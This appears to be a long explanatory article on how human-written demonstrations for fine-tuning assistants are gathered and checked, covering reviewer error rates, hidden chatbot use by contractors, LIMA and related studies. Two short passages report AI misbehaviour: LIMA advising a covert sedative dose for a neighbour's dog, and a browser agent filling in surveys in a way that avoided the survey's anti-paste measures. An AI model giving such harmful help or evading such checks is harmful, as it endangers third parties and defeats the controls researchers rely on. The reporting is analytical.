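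Planted items work best when there is one right answer. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, used them in a multiple-choice task where experts had already answered 10% of the questions. Workers earned a bonus for matching the experts, and seven who matched them less than half the time lost access to the task.

In a demonstration project, planted items are more useful for testing reviewers than writers, because an open-ended prompt has no single correct answer to check a writer's work against. A manager can add a demonstration with a deliberate mistake to the review queue and see whether the reviewer catches it. Measuring a reviewer this way takes many items. If a reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes sees 20 planted ones, the measured rate could range from about 50% to 90% by chance. With 200 planted mistakes, the range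 narrows to about 64% to 76%.

### Solving every problem twice

Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a second person can solve the same problem without seeing the first solution. OpenAI did this for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). The solutions served as demonstrations, since OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 of them.

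Freelancers on Upwork wrote the first thousand problems, and OpenAI then worked with Surge AI to collect the rest. Once the set was complete, a different worker solved each problem again. If the new final answer differed from the original, the team repaired or discarded the problem. The team then repeated the check on a smaller subset and still found disagreements on 1.7% of the problems.

Cobbe and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of the problems contain serious errors or ambiguities. This could be too high, since a worker who makes a mistake on a sound problem also causes a disagreement, or too low, since two people who misread a problem in the same way will agree. A later check, reported in *KisMATH* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning in language models, found a similar rate. Researchers compared the official answers to 1,000 of the test problems with those of OpenAI's o3 model. Among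 the disagreements, they found 11 wrong official answers and 9 ambiguous questions, or 2% of the sample. By comparison, Cobbe and colleagues cite an estimate that around 30% of the problems in MathQA, an earlier mathematics dataset, had inconsistencies.

Comparing final answers doesn't check the working. A solution can include a step that makes no sense, or two errors that cancel out, and still end with the right number. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model those mistakes too. The method also can't be used for a love letter or a business plan, which someone has to read and judge.

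### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that 10% of demonstrations are faulty, and that a reviewer catches 70% of the faulty ones but also wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. If f is the share of faulty work before the review, c the share of faults the reviewer catches and w the share of good work wrongly rejected, then the share of faulty work among accepted demonstrations is

$$f'=\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c)+(1-f)(1-w)}$$

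With these figures, it is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.855), or 3.4%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 demonstrations if the manager then adds a second reviewer with the same error rates.

| Stage | Faulty | Good | Share faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before review | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one pass | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| After a second pass with independent mistakes | 9 | 812 | 1.1% |
| After a second pass that misses the same faults | 30 | 812 | 3.6% |

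In the last case, the second reviewer makes the training set slightly worse, because they remove only good demonstrations. Two reviewers are likely to miss the same faults if they learned the job from the same guidelines or if neither knows the subject. Most real pairs probably fall between the last two rows.

Even if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second reviewer rejects about 43 good demonstrations and 21 faulty ones, so two out of three of these rejections are wrong. If writers aren't paid for rejected work, a second review may drive away careful ones. Letting reviewers edit demonstrations, as Meta did, reduces this harm.

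It's hard for a vendor to tell whether its reviewers share blind spots. Suppose 1,000 demonstrations contain 100 faults, two reviewers separately read them all and each find about 70, and someone else confirms that those faults are real. If the reviewers' misses are independent, they will have about 49 faults in common, and the vendor can estimate the total as 70 × 70 / 49 = 100. If they have identical blind spots, they will find the same 70, and the formula will give a total of 70, as if they had missed nothing. Planted faults can reveal shared blind spots, but only for the kinds of mistakes the manager thinks to plant.

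### Training and expert feedback

In the same 2021 study, Nangia and colleagues ran a randomised trial of ways to get better writing from workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages, mainly for testing models, rather than demonstrations. One group only wrote questions, and another also had to explain each one. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote in three small rounds. After each round they received feedback, and only the top 80% could continue. Experts graded every round for one of these groups, while for the other they graded the first round and the best workers graded the rest.

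The researchers wanted questions that people could answer but that were difficult for models. The table shows how much worse the language model RoBERTa did than people on questions where all the human answers agreed.

| Method | Gap between people and the model | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing only | 7.0 points | $1.75 |
| Writing with explanations | 5.5 points | $2.00 |
| Training, with feedback mostly from other workers | 9.7 points | $5.00 |
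| Training, with feedback from experts | 13.9 points | $3.76 |

Expert feedback was more effective than feedback from other workers, and it was cheaper, at $4.23 per question including the cost of the experts' time. The experts also agreed with each other much more, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.33 for the workers. Asking for explanations didn't help, and in a sample of 100, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others.

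The trial can't separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, because the two trained groups also lost their weaker members. Only 20% of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round. The harder questions also didn't clearly make better training data, since models fine-tuned on the expert group's questions did not do substantially better on the other groups' questions, though about 1,500 questions may be too few to show a benefit. The trial is therefore good evidence for having experts do the grading, but weak evidence that their feedback would improve an assistant.

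### Can a developer rely on the vendor's review?

Touvron and colleagues reported that models trained on different vendors' data performed very differently, but they gave no figures and didn't say why. The vendors might have recruited different people, allowed different amounts of time or received different prompts. If the vendors reviewed the data before delivering it, their reviews did not remove the differences. Touvron and colleagues concluded that developers should check data themselves even when they buy it from a vendor.

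A vendor paid for each demonstration it delivers has a reason to pass doubtful work. Even an honest vendor's reviewers probably learned the task from the same managers as its writers, and will share the writers' misreadings. The developer's own review of the demonstrations comes closer to the independent second pass in the table above.

Meta carefully compared people's answers with its fine-tuned model's answers in 180 examples. A random sample of that size can expose a bad vendor but can't reliably rank two good ones. If 3.4% of one vendor's demonstrations and 1.1% of another's are faulty, samples of 180 will contain about six and two faulty demonstrations on average, but either sample could easily contain three or four. Comparing models fine-tuned on each vendor's answers to the same prompts would be a more direct test.

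### Answers secretly written with chatbots

Reviewers look for bad answers, so they can miss a good one that a contractor secretly took from a chatbot. Developers often train on model-written answers openly, but in this case the developer has paid for a person's writing and doesn't know that it got a chatbot's.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how common this was. In June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise abstracts from a medical journal, and received 46 distinct summaries. To identify the synthetic ones, they trained a classifier on summaries people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and on 320 that they generated with ChatGPT. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries held out of its training.

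The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as synthetic, and it gave 15 of them (33%) at least a 98% probability of being synthetic. These two figures are the source of the widely quoted range of 33% to 46%. Because there were so few summaries, the uncertainty is larger than that range suggests. The outer limits of the two confidence intervals are 20% and 61%.

The researchers then checked the labels against records of the workers' typing and pasting. The classifier had labelled all five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything as human, but five summaries are weak evidence. A classifier that mislabelled 45% of human-written summaries would still have a 5% chance of labelling all five correctly. Among the 13 pasted summaries that shared less than 10% of their text with the original abstract, the classifier had labelled 10 as synthetic.

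Summarising an abstract resembles writing a demonstration, since in both tasks the worker writes an answer to a prompt. But these workers earned a dollar for about four minutes' work and had passed no writing test, so the estimate may not apply to a vendor's experts.

In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the task to 168 people on Prolific in July 2023 and estimated that 33% to 35% had used a chatbot. They then randomly assigned 720 more people to nine conditions. Estimated use was 27.6% with no precautions and 15.9% when the researchers both directly asked people not to use chatbots and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Asking people to write "in your own words" had little effect. The researchers also found near-certain evidence of cheating, such as text copied from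 ChatGPT's interface, for 31 people, of whom only 11 admitted to using a chatbot.

Prevention had a drawback, because among summaries that the classifier judged human, those by people who had received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Synthetic summaries kept 40.1% of these keywords, while human summaries kept 31.2%. A reviewer who scores answers for completeness would therefore tend to accept chatbot summaries and reject human ones, so strict review could raise the proportion of synthetic text in the training set.

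The synthetic summaries were also much more alike. If a third of the demonstrators used the same chatbot for all their work, that chatbot would supply a third of the training mixture, probably far more than any one person would. A developer counting accounts would still see a large and varied pool.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. These rules flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

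The Prolific figure doesn't show that chatbot use there has fallen since 2023, because the two studies used different tasks and detection methods. Typing a short opinion about drones takes little effort, while summarising a medical abstract is tedious. Xu and Malkin also couldn't confirm who had used a chatbot. With about 50 people on each platform, the estimates are rough, but the gap between the platforms is far too wide to be due to chance.

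Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of people on Mechanical Turk may still have used a chatbot when copy and paste was blocked. Many others gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The survey recorded no keystrokes for 13.7% of responses, perhaps because these people had disabled the code that collected them. In February 2026 the researchers also tested browser agents, programs that can fill in a web page for a user. Anthropic's agent completed 18 of 30 surveys with pasting blocked. It typed without triggering the browser's usual keyboard events, though a check for missing events could detect it.

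*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers written by chatbots. This figure counts researchers who noticed the practice, not workers who engaged in it, so it can't be compared with the other percentages. It also depends on how closely the researchers looked. Those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing reported chatbot-written answers more often than those with one or two.

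### Spam and false identities

In 2025 Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI program to help train Google's AI. According to Futurism's summary of the story, the program was supposed to use experts in their fields. But between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted a large amount of bad work, which the documents describe as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes", and many of them still got paid.

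Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. Both accounts could be true, since a vendor can pay for spam and then delete it. Outsiders can't determine how much spam reached Google, which is the point in dispute. But paying for spam weakens the case for trusting the vendor's checks, because people who get paid for gibberish have an incentive to submit more.

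Some contributors are not who they claim to be. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on AI-training platforms, including an advertisement with a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. Differences in pay between countries presumably help explain the demand. When an account has been sold, the person writing the demonstrations is not the person who passed the screening test. The buyer may well write good demonstrations, but the developer no longer knows who wrote them or whether one person is working through several accounts.

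Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of participants on Mechanical Turk had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, while nobody on Prolific did. Related addresses suggest coordination, but don't prove that any two accounts belonged to the same person. Checking identity only at registration can't detect the later sale of an account. Regular video checks would catch more buyers, but the vendor would then hold more biometric recordings of the kind that leaked from Mercor.

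### The cost of false accusations

A detector's value depends on how many people are cheating. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues gave the commercial detector GPTZero ten ChatGPT summaries, and it identified six. Suppose a detector catches 60% of chatbot users and flags 5% of honest writers (the 5% is invented). The table applies these rates to two pools of 1,000 people, with levels of chatbot use like those Xu and Malkin found on the two platforms.

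| | 8% use chatbots | 84% use chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot users flagged | 48 | 504 |
| Honest writers flagged | 46 | 8 |
| Honest writers as a share of those flagged | 49% | 2% |

Dismissing everyone the detector flags would be reasonable in the second pool but only slightly better than tossing a coin in the first, which is closer to what a vendor hopes to have after careful screening.

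False positives add up when a writer is tested repeatedly. If each honest demonstration has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged as chatbot-written, someone who writes 100 of them has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A vendor that waits for five flags would wrongly accuse only about 0.3% of such writers if the errors were independent, but they won't be for someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. Style is also a poor clue because developers want demonstrators to write as a good assistant would.

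Keystroke records offer better evidence but need careful interpretation. On Mechanical Turk in 2023, workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but the classifier at its stricter setting labelled 26 of those 41 as human. Many workers had pasted in parts of the abstract to rework. Xu and Malkin's narrower rule avoids some of these false alarms, but it misses anyone who reads an answer on a phone and retypes it. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people would do this for a short survey, but an expert who can save most of a well-paid hour has much more reason to.

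Switching between browser tabs is weaker evidence. A rule based on frequent switching picked out about 24 of the 46 people Xu and Malkin already suspected, along with about 18 they did not (calculated from the accuracy scores they report). The rule would probably do worse with demonstrators, who ought to leave the page to check facts.

Speed is also an unreliable sign of chatbot use. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen chatbot use treated unusually fast work as a sign of it. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Of the 44 researchers, 17 had rejected submissions over suspected chatbot use, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment.

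Vendors can also monitor a contractor's whole screen, as the screenshots leaked from Mercor suggest. A screen recording can show a chatbot in another window, which a keystroke log can't, but it won't show a second device. Vendors don't appear to publish error rates for their monitoring, so outsiders can't tell how many of the contractors dismissed by vendors are innocent.

Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, reports workers' complaints of opaque dismissals, but such accounts don't show how many dismissals are wrong. A dismissal without an explanation may still be justified, but the worker has no way to contest it. A vendor could measure how often its software makes false accusations by having some demonstrators work in a supervised room without a chatbot, then counting how many the software flags.

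## Are a thousand well-chosen demonstrations enough?

Having several people check every demonstration is expensive for a set of 30,000 but manageable for a set of 1,000. Whether 1,000 are enough depends on how much the model has to learn from them. The best-known evidence that a small set can work comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a project by researchers at Meta and three universities. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. They called the resulting assistant LIMA, for "less is more for alignment".

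### Where the thousand examples came from

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens | Share of all answer tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

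Web communities supplied 750 of the examples. Zhou and colleagues describe the other 250 as manually written, but they wrote only 200 themselves. They sampled the remaining 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks, and lightly edited some of them.

Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on each answer. The researchers selected from it in several steps:

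1. They sorted the sites into 75 on science and technology and 99 on other subjects, dropped five niche ones, and sampled so that the largest sites didn't dominate.
2. On each site they took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense on their own.
3. They kept the top answer to each question if it had a score of at least 10.
4. They discarded answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers.
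5. They removed links, images and most formatting, but kept code blocks and lists.

Nobody recruited or tested the people who wrote these answers. Instead of a screening test, the researchers relied on readers' votes, which rated the answer rather than the writer. Votes worked less well on Reddit, where jokes often beat helpful replies, so the researchers picked the 150 stories and poems they took from it by hand. In the 200 answers they wrote themselves, they aimed for a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

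The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows that the researchers wrote only about a tenth of the answer text used in training, while wikiHow's how-to articles supplied about half. These shares count every answer token equally, as the loss formula in the first section does. The true wikiHow share was somewhat smaller because the researchers cut off examples at 2,048 tokens. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a small set can work, but weaker evidence that a few known people could write all of it.

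### How LIMA compared with other assistants

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants available in April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA.

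All four competitors had different base models from LIMA's. Three of them either won more often than they lost or had more training than LIMA. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is fairer, because the researchers trained Alpaca from the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Workers preferred LIMA's answers more often than Alpaca's, so the smaller set was better in this case.

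Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They judged that 44 met the requirements of the prompt and rated 25 of those as excellent. Most of the 50 prompts resembled something in the training set, at least in format. On 20 prompts that didn't, LIMA failed four, which is 20% compared with 12% of the original 50, but the samples are too small to show a real difference. The test may also have been somewhat easy for LIMA, because the researchers who wrote 230 of the test prompts had been in close contact with a group that wrote training prompts, and the two groups said they shared some assumptions.

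### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why the small set worked, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on different sets of examples. They then had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of each resulting model's answers from 1 to 6.

- **Diversity.** A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored significantly higher than one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something.
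- **Quality.** The filtered Stack Exchange answers also beat 2,000 unfiltered ones, by about half a point.
- **Quantity.** Increasing the number of filtered answers up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

The quantity result has had the most influence, but the grading scale may have helped to produce it. ChatGPT graded the answers, and its instructions reserved the top score for those that were easy to follow because they used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model can learn to write lists from a few hundred examples, after which a grade based on them will improve little. The quality result has a similar weakness, since the filter selected for length and an impersonal style as well as for readers' votes.

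A few extra examples could make a large difference where the set had a gap. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and the model trained on them stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads. A new model trained on all 1,030 examples gave excellent replies 76.1% of the time, up from 45.2%, and failed on 1 of 46 turns, compared with 15 of 42 before. In another trial, six examples with elaborate formats, such as a product page with set headings, helped the model produce a structured marketing plan, even though none of the examples contained one.

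LIMA was weaker on safety. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers answered them with full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food that would "look natural", it recommended a sedating antihistamine and offered dosing guidelines. The user hadn't stated the harmful intent openly, and 13 examples can cover few of the ways people disguise it.

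### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining data includes expert explanations as well as forum quarrels and lists of homework questions, and on this view demonstrations mainly show the model which of these to imitate. If that is right, they reason, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

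The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be demonstrations that gave a model substantial knowledge or skill it had lacked. Showing that a thousand examples are too few for some task is much easier, but it is a different finding. A base model might already have a skill and still need 10,000 examples to use it reliably, and a thousand examples might teach a model something new. Several later experiments address one of these questions, but people often cite them as answers to both.

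### Three examples and no training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis without changing the base model. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three handwritten question-and-answer pairs in front of each user's request, about 1,000 tokens in all. The base model then continues the pattern. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5, given by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

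| Base model | With URIAL | The developer's own assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With two of the three base models, the URIAL prompt did slightly better than the developer's fine-tuning. This is decent evidence that the base models already had most of what these test questions required. But open models did worse than OpenAI's on mathematics and coding with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues say that fine-tuning may still be necessary for tasks such as coding.

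The same researchers also measured what fine-tuning had changed. They had Llama 2-Chat 7B answer 1,000 prompts, then checked which token its base model would have predicted at each point in the answers. The chat model's token was the base model's most likely one 77.7% of the time and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. The differences were concentrated in words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember" and in safety disclaimers.

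These percentages probably make fine-tuning look more superficial than it is, because the base model was always continuing text that the assistant had written. In a 250-token answer, the remaining 7.8% would be about 20 tokens, and one of them may determine whether the base model answers the question or asks another. In a calculation, one wrong digit can make every later step wrong.

The writer also matters in URIAL. Somebody had to write its three answers carefully, modelling their structure on ChatGPT's. Adding unpolished examples to the prompt worked much less well, scoring 3.18 with Llama 2 7B. With Mistral 7B, a different set of three polished examples scored almost the same as the original set, so the result didn't depend on one lucky choice of examples.

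### When more examples help

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured performance on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of increasing size, up to 10,000 examples. Performance in mathematics, coding, following instructions and answering multi-step questions kept rising and roughly followed a power law:

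$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Suppose, with invented figures, that b is 5 and that a model trained on 1,000 examples gets 40% of problems right. Ten times as many examples would multiply its accuracy by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, and bring it to 63%. Each additional example helps less than the one before, but the gains don't stop at a thousand. (They must stop eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

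The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as more examples were added.

They also compared two models made from Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On new school mathematics problems, the LIMA-trained model got 14.7% right and the GSM8K-trained model got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o apparently favored the LIMA-trained model's pleasant, chatty manner even though most of its answers were wrong.

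This casts some doubt on LIMA's results, which also came from asking which of two answers was better. The doubt matters less for requests such as a poem or advice about a shy child, where manner is a large part of what the user wants. Both models learned from 1,000 examples, so the comparison shows that the choice of examples matters but doesn't show that a thousand are too few.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude from these gains that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". But they acknowledge that the models may have been learning to apply reasoning they already had, which would be compatible with it. They tested new knowledge more directly by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended, then asking questions that required combining an event with another fact. Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. So fine-tuning can add some facts, but the original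 hypothesis is that a model's knowledge is learned "almost entirely" in pretraining, and a hundred facts are very few compared with what a model learns there.

Two of the three researchers worked at Scale AI, and the third did the work there. As a vendor, Scale AI benefits if customers believe they need more demonstrations. The finding is still credible because most of the experiments used public models and datasets that anyone can test.

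### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two projects found that small sets could bring large gains in mathematics after all. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a chain of reasoning and a solution for each. They removed questions that were badly formatted or that either of two smaller models could solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favoring longer chains of reasoning, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them.

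The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a test for strong high-school students, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Fine-tuning set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for diversity | 26.7 | 91.2 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 90.6 |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
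| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 |

The selected thousand did about as well as the full set and needed 7 hours of processor time instead of 394. But the AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The researchers estimate that training on all 59,000 could score anywhere from 13 points lower to 20 points higher than training on the selected set. It is more certain that the selected set beats the one chosen only for diversity, by an estimated 10 to 40 points.

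In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 examples and reported scores of 57.1% on the AIME and 94.8% on a related mathematics test. An earlier model trained on about a hundred times as many examples scored 6.5% and 59.2%. They propose that a small set can bring out complex reasoning if pretraining covered the necessary mathematics, the model has room to reason at length, and the demonstrations show how to use that knowledge. These conditions might explain why Raghavendra and colleagues saw steadier gains from more data, since GSM8K's solutions are only a few lines long and they used older models.

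Neither result means that a developer could hire someone to write a thousand solutions, train a base model on them and stop there. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been trained as an assistant on other demonstrations. Muennighoff and colleagues also report that a model trained on 800,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME, well above their own model's score, though a different model had written its examples. Choosing the problems also took a lot of work. Ye and colleagues narrowed tens of millions of problems down to 817, using other models to discard the easier ones.

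A model, Gemini, wrote the solutions for s1, and an automated grader judged only 53.6% of the selected ones correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. Keeping them may work for long chains of reasoning that include checking and backtracking, but that's a poor reason to accept wrong answers about drug doses from demonstrators.

### How much information does fine-tuning add?

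Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms such as "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that makes the experiments comparable. They measure how much has to be added to a model before it can do a task:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P): \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

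T is a task, δ is a target score on it, and θ is the model. P_θ is a program that can use the model, and len(P) is the program's length in bits, including any prompt, training examples or new parameters. C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program with access to a pretrained model can reach the target on many tasks that would otherwise be very complex.

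On GSM8K, the base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as much, and longer programs added little. This fits both sides' results, since a few examples can bring out most of an ability, while the last few points may take far more.

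A smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, needed a much larger program. Its score on the same problems kept rising until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model. How superficial fine-tuning is therefore depends on the base model and on how good the developer wants the assistant to be.

The definition also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Researchers can show that a short program exists by finding one, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also set no threshold for how short or how good a program must be. The measure counts the length of the final program but not the work of finding it, which matters to a developer planning a budget. For example, it would leave out the work of reading a million examples to choose a thousand.

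### Why Meta stopped at 27,540

Meta's work on Llama 2, published two months after LIMA, is the best-documented case of a large developer choosing a smaller set. Meta found many public fine-tuning datasets too poor or too uniform, especially for conversation, so it first collected several thousand better examples through its vendors. Meta's own examples gave better results than millions of third-party ones, and it stopped collecting at 27,540 examples.

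Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, over 27 times as many as LIMA used, and didn't publish results for smaller or larger sets of the same quality. Its account supports choosing quality over quantity, but doesn't show whether another developer should stop at 1,000, 27,540 or 100,000. Meta also stopped because, in a check of 180 examples, it found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the human writers' answers. It moved more of its effort to preference comparisons and eventually collected over 1.4 million. Meta could accept gaps in its demonstrations because it planned much more training afterwards, whereas LIMA had no further training.

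### What makes an example good?

The advice to choose quality is harder to follow because researchers disagree on what quality means. Zhou and colleagues judged it by readers' votes, length and an impersonal style, so LIMA's filters would have rejected a correct but brief answer. Muennighoff and colleagues judged it mainly by clean formatting and treated difficulty as a separate criterion, which means a wrong solution could pass their filters.

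Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested which simple measurements predict that an example will be useful. They measured each example's length, the rarity of the words in its answer, the similarity in meaning between its prompt and answer, and its response ratio (answer length divided by prompt length). They sorted each dataset by one measure at a time, split it into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each part. Doing this with two base models and two datasets took 48 training runs.

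The response ratio was the most reliable predictor. Models trained on the examples with the highest ratios became better at predicting held-out answers. Closeness in meaning also seemed to help in one dataset, but nearly half of the examples with the highest response ratios there were also in the part closest in meaning. In the other dataset, the part with middling closeness did best, but it lost its lead when the researchers removed the examples with the highest response ratios, many of which were in that part.

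A fairly mechanical explanation is that fine-tuning of this kind usually trains the model only on the answers, so longer answers relative to the prompts provide more training for the same token budget. If each prompt has 100 tokens and each answer has 10, a budget of 1.1 million tokens includes 100,000 answer tokens. If each answer also has 100 tokens, the same budget includes 550,000. The two datasets also contain many exercises with very short answers, such as a single letter, so the ratio partly separates writing tasks from multiple-choice questions.

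The evidence is preliminary. The researchers ran each experiment once, on a tenth of each dataset, and a language model's scores for the finished models' answers overlapped heavily. Their main measure is also open to question, because Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's answers got better while its predictions of held-out text got worse, and they chose the final version by reading its answers to 50 prompts.

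A vendor shouldn't pay demonstrators by response ratio, because they could raise it by padding every answer. None of the four measures would show whether an answer was true. The measures can help a developer sort a million existing examples, but to judge a thousand new ones, the developer would do better to have people read them.

### Choosing writers for a small set

Each writer has more influence in a small set. Someone who contributes 200 demonstrations supplies 20% of a set of 1,000, but only 0.7% of Llama 2's. The writer in the first section who nearly always opened with a compliment would raise the overall rate from 5% to 22% in the small set, but only to 5.6% in the large one. The effect is even stronger for rare kinds of request. One person could write 13 refusals in a day and so set the example for every refusal the assistant gives. This influence also makes small sets attractive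 to developers who want to instil particular values.

A few people whom the developer already knows could also write a small set. If a good demonstration takes an hour, five people working 40 hours a week could write 1,000 in five weeks. At the $111 an hour that Mercor says its experts average, the set would cost $111,000. At the same speed and pay, a set as large as Llama 2's would take one person about 13 years and cost roughly $3 million, so the developer would have to recruit strangers and rely on screening tests. A developer working with five colleagues can read their earlier work, discuss disagreements and have everybody review the whole set.

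Five colleagues may share blind spots and know too few subjects. LIMA's researchers partly avoided this by selecting answers from hundreds of strangers and writing only a fifth of the examples themselves. A developer could similarly collect answers from specialists and have a small team choose and edit them. LIMA's 30 dialogues suggest that a few dozen examples can teach a new form of interaction. For a skill such as mathematical reasoning, it is safer to fine-tune on increasing portions of the specialists' work and stop paying for more once accuracy on new problems levels off.

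## How does the writers' style carry over into the assistant?

Researchers mostly agree that a thousand demonstrations can change how a model writes, even if they disagree about whether that many can teach it mathematics. Demonstrations clearly affect the length, layout and tone of an assistant's answers, and probably affect its opening words and vocabulary. It is much less certain that they give an assistant a regional dialect.

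### What models copied from ChatGPT

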